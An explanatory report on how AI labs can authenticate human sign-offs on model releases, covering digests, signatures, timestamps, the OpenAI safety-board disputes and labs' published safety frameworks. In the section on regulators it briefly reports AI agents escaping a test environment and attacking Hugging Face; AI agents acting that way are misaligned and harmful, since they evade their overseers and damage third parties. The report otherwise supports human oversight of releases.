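# Authenticating human approval of model releases and safety sign-offs inside AI labs

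## What a sign-off has to prove

A release sign-off is a recorded decision by an authorised person that an AI model may go into use, or that it has met a safety requirement. Before a release, lab staff test the model, write a safety report and present the case to the approvers, whom the lab's rules authorise to decide. The approvers decide on a release candidate, which is the exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), settings and safeguards that the lab proposes to release.

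One model can need several sign-offs. OpenAI moves its models from research to internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work, and then to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each of these moves, with a possible role for an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Approval for one stage doesn't cover the next, so it matters which stage a person approved.

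The engineer who loads the model onto the servers needs to know that an approval exists and covers the files she is loading. Others, such as auditors, may need to check this much later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, but an auditor who wants to know whether a release control works will have to check actual releases to see whether the right people approved them.

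An auditor may not be able to publish what employees say in conversation. OpenAI has engaged four outside firms to assess its models from inside the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they may use technical documentation and discussions with staff, among other things. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of the firms, Apollo Research, which cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the safety lead approved a model, Apollo cannot publish that on the engineer's word alone. A signed record that Apollo could check for itself might be enough. The next section describes a dispute over OpenAI's safety board in which people had only one another's word as evidence.

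Regulators and courts have their own reasons to want proof of sign-offs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that this power is incomplete because labs don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little beyond public material. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem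 that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

No court has ruled on those allegations, and they centre on testing rather than a release. But any company facing such allegations will want to show who decided what, and on what evidence. Good records can also help the defendant. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that audited internal processes would let courts tell negligence from a true accident, which seems right as long as the records can be trusted.

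### A fictional lab and its approval record

Aldermoor is an invented AI lab. It has five approvers: Dorothea Frey, who heads safety research; Samir Haddad, the chief security officer; Joan Pritchard, the general counsel; Tomasz Bielak, who heads engineering; and Goh Wei Ling, a risk officer who answers to the board. At least three of them must agree before the lab releases a model. Aldermoor wants to release Moor-2, a model that writes and runs code. The approval record for Moor-2 fits on one page.

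| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | 7c1e…a940 |
| Digest of the settings, including safeguards | 03bd…5f17 |
| Digest of the safety report | e58a…21cc |
| Scope | Access over the internet for 40 named business customers; the weights stay inside the lab |
| Decision | Approved with conditions |
| Conditions | The filter for cyberattack requests stays on; customers' use goes through monitoring |
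| Names | D. Frey, S. Haddad, T. Bielak |
| Time | 4 March 2027, 16:10 UTC |
| Expiry | 2 June 2027, or at any change to the weights or settings |

As it stands, the page proves nothing. Anyone at Aldermoor with a word processor could have typed it, names included.

### Turning the page into evidence

The three strings of characters at the top are digests. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The program uses a hash function, whose output always has the same length. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whether the input is a one-page memo or a terabyte of weights. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, requires a hash function that is impractical to defeat in either of two ways. It should take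 impossibly long to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. A model usually consists of many files, and one digest can stand for the whole list of their digests. The section on model signing explains how.

A digest identifies a file but doesn't connect it to a person. To make that connection, each approver has a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically related numbers. She keeps the private key (also called the signing key) secret and shares the public key with everyone. She uses the private key to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

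RSA, one of the three techniques NIST approves, works even with very small numbers. Suppose Frey's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and her private key is 7.

1. Frey's device computes the digest of the approval record. Say it comes out as 4.
2. The device raises 4 to the power of her private key, 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is her signature.
3. An auditor receives the record, the signature 16 and Frey's public key. He computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.
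4. He then computes the digest of the record he was handed. If it is 4, the signature is valid. If somebody has meanwhile deleted a condition, the digest will be something else, say 9, and the check fails.

This method depends on 33 being 3 × 11. Anyone who knows those two factors can work out the private key from the public one. Factoring 33 is easy, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to factor those. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it. NIST does not expect the algorithms in this standard to resist a large quantum computer, which matters for records kept for a long time.

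All this ties a signature to a key, but not to Dorothea Frey. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. A certificate partly solves this problem. A trusted party, the certification authority, checks who Frey is and signs a statement that the public key belongs to her. The link between a key or account and one particular person is the identity binding. It needs attention because the "entity" that owns a key, in NIST's vocabulary, may also be an organisation, a device or a process. A certificate made out to "Aldermoor release server" can be valid without proving that a human approved anything. NIST also warns that if someone else generates the key pair for the owner, the owner has to trust that party not to pose as her. In a lab, that party might be the IT department.

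Two further measures protect the keys. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without letting anyone copy it out, though an intruder who can send it requests can still get things signed. A threshold, or m-of-n, rule requires any m of n named key holders to act together; Aldermoor's is 3-of-5. The lab can collect three separate signatures, or it can split a single key into five shares, any three of which produce one joint signature. Aldermoor collects separate signatures because many joint-signature schemes don't let a checker tell afterwards which three people took part. Either way, an attacker has to control three approvers' keys or shares instead of one, and the lab can still release a model when two approvers are ill.

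The signed record is an attestation, a signed statement about a file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, sorts such statements into claims about a model's digest, claims about how somebody built it, and claims that it has some property, each "as attested by identity A". An approval fits the last form, since it claims that Moor-2 has the property that Frey approved it for 40 customers. According to the paper, a signature ties an author to a claim but doesn't make the claim true, and if it turns out false, those who relied on it can trust that author less in future.

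### Six questions

Suppose an auditor finds valid signatures on the Moor-2 record. She would want to establish six things, and the signatures help much more with some of them than with others.

**Who approved?** Authentication establishes who is acting. An auditor can tell from a valid signature and a sound certificate that somebody used Frey's key on exactly this text. But if Frey has lent her signing device and its PIN to an assistant, the assistant can approve the text and the signature will still be valid. Cryptographers speak of non-repudiation when a third party can see from the signature that it came from the claimed signatory, who then cannot easily deny it. NIST's definition refers to a specific entity "in possession of the private key". The mathematics can show possession, but the lab has to make sure that only Frey ever has the key.

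**Did that person have the authority?** This is a question of authorisation, which people often confuse with authentication. Haddad lost his authority to approve when he moved to another job on 1 March. His certificate runs until December, so the signature he made on 4 March is valid and is his, but it doesn't count towards the three required signatures. To find this out, the auditor needs a dated list of approvers, which none of the signatures on the record contains.

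A sign-off has to prove which release candidate the approvers meant. If they sign an email reading "Moor-2 is fine to go" and engineers train the model a little further the following night, two sets of weights share the name. An auditor can then tell who approved and what they wrote, but not which model they meant. Digests solve this if they cover everything that matters, including filters, because the same weights with the cyberattack filter off are a different release candidate. CoSAI notes that a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so somebody also has to compare the digests again at release. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes a strict version of this for packages of documents that AI agents produce. Any change to a frozen package sends it back to the start, and approvals whose digests no longer match lapse.

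**What did the approval mean?** A sign-off has to show what use was approved and on what conditions. If the record held three valid signatures on the right digests but only the word "approved", the product team could announce a public launch when the approvers had staff use in mind. Under Liu's formal rule, an approval authorises an action only if the action is within the approval's scope, and approving one part of a package never authorises publication of the whole. The record must also include any conditions. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of a model it designated as Critical for cybersecurity, ties that designation to stronger safeguards, so an approval of that model has to include them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable permits and not a standard in force, allows three outcomes (approved, approved with conditions, denied) and would have the conditions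 written so that software can check them. Aldermoor's record has separate fields for scope, decision and conditions to make clear what was approved.

A sign-off has to prove when it was given, but the time on the record is whatever the signers or their computers' clocks put there. If Moor-2 is released without approval and causes trouble on 10 March, three approvers could sign a record the next day and date it 4 March, and every signature would still be valid. To catch this, Aldermoor needs a timestamp from someone outside the group or a transparency log, which is a shared record that people can add to but can't alter or delete from unnoticed. An entry in the log shows that the approval existed by a certain time, so a record that first appears there on 11 March can't be used to prove that approval was given on 4 March.

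**Was it informed and free?** Bielak receives the 200-page safety report at 16:05 and signs at 16:09. His signature is valid, he had the authority, and the digests match, but he can't have read the report. Reading it would not always have been enough. Liu describes a release in which the underlying record supported 60 points and a failed certificate, while the report on top showed a 100-point pass and every automated check passed. This is one developer's account of his own systems, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. Approvers will probably have more to read in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run may continue, with the full evidence-based arguments used in aviation or nuclear power as a distant model.

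A signed certificate with a cryptographic link to the evidence can prove that its issuer signed it and which evidence it refers to. It can't prove that anybody studied that evidence with care or felt able to refuse, so the auditor will have to look for signs of this in minutes, reading times, recorded objections and interviews. People tend to claim more for signatures than they can prove. *AI Deployment Authorisation*, for example, promises "non-repudiable proof of due diligence" from such a certificate.

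### Forged, compromised, coerced

The remedy for a bad approval depends heavily on its cause. In a forged approval, Frey did nothing and her key was not used. Somebody else typed her name under an email or imitated her voice on a call. Signatures protect very well against this because the forger lacks her private key. His best option is then to get a certificate in Frey's name for his own key, so the defence depends on the people who issue certificates.

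A signer is compromised when someone else controls or has altered the approver's key, account or device. The signature on the record is still mathematically valid. Frey may even have pressed the button herself, if an intruder made her screen display one record while her device signed another. Aldermoor's 3-of-5 rule helps if the five approvers use separate, well-guarded devices, but much less if they all approve through the same web page, because an intruder who alters that page can deceive all five.

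A coerced signer signs in person, with her own key, knowing what the record contains, but does so under threat or pressure. Better authentication doesn't help, because she is who she claims to be. The threshold means that someone has to pressure three people instead of one. This is a real obstacle for a blackmailer, but perhaps only a small one for a chief executive who sets all five signers' salaries.

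After a compromise, the lab should revoke the key and examine the device. Revoking the key doesn't help if the approver was coerced, because she will still be under pressure when she gets a new one. Both compromise and coercion are also hard to distinguish from regret. If Moor-2 does harm, Frey has a strong reason to claim that someone hacked her device or coerced her. Non-repudiation is meant to stop her from disowning her signature this way, but it would also bind her to a signature that an intruder made.

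## OpenAI's safety board and approvals reported by word of mouth

In 2022 and 2023, people at OpenAI disagreed at least three times about whether a model had passed a safety review, or needed one. The disputes became public through press reports and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

At the time, the Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. OpenAI shared this board with Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied the supercomputers for its new models. According to Microsoft's statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021. Microsoft called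 the board a joint one, so staff of both companies presumably sat on it, but that description doesn't identify the individuals whose approval counted.

OpenAI's directors, who governed its nonprofit parent and could dismiss Altman, were a separate body from the safety board. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, described the safety board's methods in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to the live notes of Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. So even firm proof that the safety board had approved a model would not show how good the review was.

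### The features that Toner asked about

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported one of the disputes in The New Yorker in April 2026. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* takes this account from Farrow's thread about the article and adds the caution "if accurate". The model was almost certainly GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023.

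Farrow and Marantz's account is reporting, not sworn testimony. It draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found the rival lab Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz as describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Much of the material comes from people who had fallen out with Altman.

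Toner has explained why she might have preferred a document to another conversation. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman could always come up with an innocuous-sounding explanation when the directors raised a concern, and that they had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She wasn't under oath, and this is one side's account of a bitter quarrel. Still, with a panel's written decision, a director can check what she has been told rather than only decide whether to believe it.

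If the report is right, Altman's statement was false, but he may not have known that. Someone might have misinformed him, or the panel might have approved a group of features that he mistook for the complete list.

### The exemption that Murati checked

The best-documented dispute is over whether a new model had to go through OpenAI's safety board. In May 2026 the court in Oakland saw a video deposition of Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". According to TechYes (2026), which reposted The Verge's report, she checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She testified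 that Kwon's account differed from Altman's and that she sent the model through the safety board anyway.

Murati testified under oath about her own conversations with Altman and Kwon, but she did not witness whatever Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had said that no law required a review, and Altman had repeated this as "Legal says it doesn't have to go through the board", their accounts would differ without either of them having lied. There is no evidence that this happened, but her testimony doesn't rule it out.

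Sutskever's evidence was second-hand, so it isn't independent support. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for three directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him about that section in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, and that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about the matter and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He explained that he had thought he knew, but only from second-hand knowledge.

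The two sworn witnesses therefore rely on a single source. The account of Kwon's opinion that the directors read had passed through Murati and then Sutskever, and the disputed version had passed through Altman before that. Sutskever said no new facts had since changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. His fear is understandable if he believed what he had written, but disappearing email is a poor way to preserve evidence.

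The witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence respectively. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year beforehand, which may have made him quick to believe bad news about Altman. But he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which gave him a reason not to damage it. Murati called her criticism "completely management related". When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

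### The test in India

Farrow and Marantz also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account. Microsoft had no clearance from the joint safety board, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

On this account, Microsoft made the decision and OpenAI objected. The complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. Windows Central summarises a report making this claim, which appeared after his dismissal and return in November 2023, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to fire him.

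In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* presented evidence that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India in November 2022, and that it already had some of the problems that later made Bing notorious. In mid-March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing preview had run on an early GPT-4 for five weeks, which goes back only to early February (Fortune, 2023). The public evidence therefore doesn't show that the chatbot tested in India was GPT-4, and for that claim we depend on the journalists who reported it and their sources.

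### Altman's reply, the law firm and the court

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general defence of his character doesn't show what Kwon had said to him or which features the panel had approved.

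OpenAI's main reply was that Musk's lawsuit was primarily an attempt to undermine a competitor of his own AI business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This is a fair reason for caution about how the evidence was selected, since Musk's lawyers were using the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers also got one witness to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. Neither argument is relevant to whether a particular approval existed. Eddy's questions to Sutskever were much more relevant, because they showed how little Sutskever had verified.

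Altman returned within days of being dismissed, and a committee of the new board, with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI announced the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. This seems to conflict with TechCrunch's account of India as a red flag, but the directors may have minded the silence about the test more than the test itself. The firm's finding about the directors' reasons would hold whether or not the safety panel had approved every feature. Sutskever testified that investigators had interviewed him, but said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

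The trial was not designed to settle these questions either. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, and a jury could decide that claim without deciding what Altman told Murati. Eddy mentioned that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant to the case. That ruling allowed lawyers to ask about the events, but it didn't establish whose account was true.

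### What a signed record would have settled

The problem in the first two episodes was that someone other than the approver passed on the decision. Nobody has accused anyone at OpenAI of forging a signature in any of these episodes. The person who heard the decision secondhand had to ask the approver, as Murati did, or look in the files, as Toner did. Both checks seem to have worked, because a director and a chief technology officer were suspicious enough to make them and senior enough to get an answer. An engineer who hears from the chief executive that Legal has cleared a model will probably not call the general counsel to check. Murati's check also gave her only a second conversation as evidence, and lawyers were still asking witnesses about it years later.

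Suppose Aldermoor's chief executive tells the company's directors that the approvers have cleared Moor-2 with web browsing and long-term memory. A director who doubts this can open the approval record. She needs the digest of the settings rather than the weights, because the same weights can run with browsing on or off. She also needs a scope field that lists the approved features in plain words, because no director can tell from "03bd…5f17" whether browsing is included. If the list contains memory but not browsing, she can see within a minute that the approvers didn't clear browsing, and the signatures show that nobody edited the list after the approvers signed.

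A missing record is harder for her to interpret. The panel in Toner's case might have approved a feature orally and never written it down, so an empty file wouldn't prove that the approval was missing. Aldermoor can avoid this problem with a rule that an approval counts only once it is in the log. The chief executive then can't excuse a missing entry by saying that the panel did agree.

Several fields would have helped an investigator of the test in India. With a digest of the weights, she could have compared the chatbot of November 2022 with GPT-4 instead of relying on anonymous sources. The scope field would have shown whether the approval covered members of the public in India, and the names would have shown whether people from both companies had signed. An independently confirmed time would have shown whether they signed before the launch. However, if Microsoft knowingly went ahead without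 clearance, a better record would only have made the breach easier to prove. To prevent it, the companies would have needed servers that run a model only with a valid approval, which the section on Google's deployment gate covers.

### Exemptions need signatures too

The approval record from the previous section would not have helped Murati much. She would have found no approval for GPT-4 Turbo, which fits Altman's account as well as hers, because he had told her that none was necessary. To check his claim, she would have needed a record of the exemption.

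Say that Aldermoor trains a faster version of Moor-2 in April, and the chief executive tells Tomasz Bielak, the head of engineering, that Joan Pritchard, the general counsel, has exempted it from review. Bielak should be able to ask for something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digest of the new weights | 91fa…0b3e |
| Earlier approval it relies on | Moor-2, 4 March 2027 |
| Rule that allows the exemption | Release policy, section 6: minor updates |
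| What changed, and the evidence | Faster answers; results of the capability tests attached, with their digest |
| Scope | The same 40 customers, the same conditions |
| Names | Those who decided, each with a signature |
| Time and expiry | 20 April 2027; until 2 June 2027 |

If no such record exists, Bielak treats the model as unreviewed, whatever the chief executive has told him. If there is one and Pritchard has signed it, he can tell from it that she made the decision and why, even if he thinks she is wrong.

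Pritchard's signature alone shouldn't be enough, though, because an exemption releases the model just as an approval does. If three of five approvers must agree to a release while one lawyer can exempt a model from the rule, anyone in a hurry will go to the lawyer. Aldermoor should require the same three signatures for an exemption. It also needs the dated list of who holds which office, so that nobody has to rely on a witness's memory. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title.

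Such a record would not show whether Altman lied to Murati or misunderstood Kwon. It also would not protect a general counsel from a chief executive who pressures him to sign, a problem discussed in the section on Challenger.

### Whether a review was required at all

Even if Kwon had signed an exemption, people could still have disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The answer depends on what the rule means, and a signature can only show how the signer interpreted it.

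The trigger that Microsoft described in 2023 is a capability threshold that applies before a model's first release or downstream deployment. Engineers could disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo was a new model having its first release or a cheaper GPT-4, which the safety board already knew. Comparing digests could show that the weights differ, but not whether the difference was large enough to matter. Similarly, someone at Microsoft could have believed in good faith that the Indian test, a limited trial in one country, was not yet a release. It's also unclear whether the companies were already using the rule in this form in November 2022.

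The rule is also circular. A model needs a review if it is capable enough, but the reviewers' job included finding out how capable it is. Anyone who claims an exemption before the model has been tested is claiming to know part of the result. A legal department is badly placed to make that claim. Lawyers can say whether a statute or a contract requires a review, but the people who test the model should judge whether it has passed a capability threshold. The Aldermoor exemption therefore has a field for test results.

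A lab could prevent most arguments about which changes need a new approval by requiring one for every change. Aldermoor's approval of Moor-2 lapses at any change to the weights or settings, and a computer can check for changes by comparing digests. But if five senior people have to approve every small correction, they will soon start signing without reading, which is a worse problem than a dispute about the rule. Some exemption for minor updates seems unavoidable, and then somebody has to decide what is minor.

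Murati sent the model through the safety board while the disagreement was still open. This seems right to me as a default for any lab, since an unnecessary review usually takes days or weeks, while a lab can't undo harm that an unreviewed model has already done. The default works only if someone has the authority to insist on a review when the chief executive believes it is unnecessary, which depends on the lab's release rules.

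## Who may approve a release under the labs' published rules

An auditor who has checked Dorothea Frey's signature still has to find out whether Frey was entitled to approve Moor-2. At a real lab, the auditor would start with the company's published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and scores the frameworks on 65 criteria, including some on governance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, meaning internal and external oversight, as an element these policies share. The frameworks usually give approval power to an office, such as the chief executive, or to a committee, so the auditor then has to establish who held that office or sat on that committee on the day of the approval.

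### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, what safeguards they have and whether their benefits justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

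The board and the trust are normally told about an approval but don't give it. The exception is when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. This second check seems sensible, since a lab could justify almost any release by pointing to its rivals.

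The policy doesn't assign anyone to judge whether the role was major, though. Interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duties, so the officer may end up deciding whether their own approval is enough. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute raised a similar problem. An auditor who finds only two approvals would have to read the report and work out how much depended on the marginal argument.

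The previous major version of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the same two officers. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, they decided on the basis of a report on whether a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability or whether its safeguards were good enough. If they wanted to deploy the model, they had to share the decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Now they have to share it promptly after approving the report. An auditor could have proved a breach of the old rule by finding that the board received the decision the day after the release, but the new rule may allow this. Version 2.2 also required the two officers to approve the stricter set of safeguards again at least once a year.

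Matching an approval to a model is also harder now. Suppose the two officers approve a Risk Report in March and Anthropic releases a new model in May. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis. The policy sets out the approval steps for Risk Reports but not for these analyses. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so there should be at least one approval for the May model. The policy is unclear on whether the chief executive must approve it too. A record for each release, with digests like those in Aldermoor's, would remove the doubt.

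Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between two reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Because this review happens after the decision, the reviewers will depend on whatever notes people kept at the time.

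The policy requires extensive documentation, including the reasons for each decision and a log of changes to the policy, but it doesn't require a signed approval or a record of who gave it. Anthropic may well keep such records anyway, and notifying the board and the trust of a decision should leave some trace.

An auditor also has to check each approval against the version of the rules that applied at the time. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It keeps the old ones online with their dates, most of them with the changes marked, so an auditor can look up the right one (Anthropic, 2026). Aldermoor could make this lookup unnecessary by including the version of its release policy in the approval record.

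### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decision more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for one year at a time, its members. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". An auditor who finds no recommendation in the file therefore can't conclude that nobody authorised the release.

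At OpenAI, then, only one person has to approve a release, but that person may be standing in for the chief executive. If a vice-president approves a release, the auditor needs a second document, dated before the release, in which the chief executive designates her. The framework's decision-making rules don't require one. Without it, the auditor can't tell from the records whether the chief executive designated her in conversation or she made that up.

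The board of directors may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described a stronger role for the committee, which could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The power to reverse a decision or delay a release helps only if the directors hear of the decision in time, and the framework sets no deadline for telling them.

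When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination. This rule would have helped Mira Murati in 2023, because the legal department has no say in the decision and a claim that Legal had exempted GPT-4 Turbo would have been irrelevant. However, a chief executive who wants a quick release can still accept that the framework covers the model and then approve it without the group's advice.

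OpenAI promises to document the reports that the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. It also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it does not promise to record who made the final decision. An auditor might find a complete record of the group's non-binding advice but have to infer from the release that the chief executive agreed.

The same framework expects more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure for highly capable models, but one executive can release such a model. Putting one person in charge makes it clear who is responsible if things go wrong, but it is a weakness for authentication. Anyone who takes over that person's account, or has leverage over them, can get a release approved without involving anyone else.

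These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the text dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training, published on 28 September, may show the direction of the rewrite. Under these guidelines, several senior leaders should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, gives the head or vice-president of a research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express,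 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

If OpenAI extended the veto to releases, its release rule would be much stricter than it is now. With three reviewers, it would be a 3-of-3 rule, but its strength would depend on whether silence counts as approval. If a run goes ahead unless somebody objects, a reviewer who misses the request has in effect approved it, and an attacker only has to keep the request from reaching her. To prove approval later, the lab needs a signed yes from each reviewer. According to IT之家, OpenAI already proposes that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. An unanswered approval request could work the same way.

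### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to a committee but does not specify which one. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version lists three internal councils as examples. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Microsoft's February 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates.

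An outsider can't tell from either document whose signature would count. At Google DeepMind, an auditor would need the council's membership list, quorum rules and minutes, along with evidence that this was the right council for the model. The council secretary's signature on a decision would show that the secretary recorded a vote, but not who attended or how they voted.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
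|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | A corporate governance body, for example one of three councils |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; no other power to reverse in the policy | Board of directors | Not specified |
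| Does internal use need approval? | The officer approves "relevant" decisions; Risk Reports review some of them later | Yes, for significant agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, for large-scale use of some models |
| Promised record | Risk Report with reasons; decision and comments go to board and trust | Reports to the advisory group, its decision and reasoning; public reasons for major deployments | Safety case |
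| Approver absent, or runs the project | No rule | Chief executive can designate someone; no rule on conflicts of interest | No rule |

### Absent approvers and approvers with a stake

The last row of the table would matter if, for example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fell ill in the week of a launch. The policy doesn't specify whether the chief executive could then decide alone or whether a deputy could step in. The company presumably has some arrangement, but the engineer who loads the model needs to know what it is. Otherwise, someone could easily lie about covering for the officer, and the engineer would find it hard to check.

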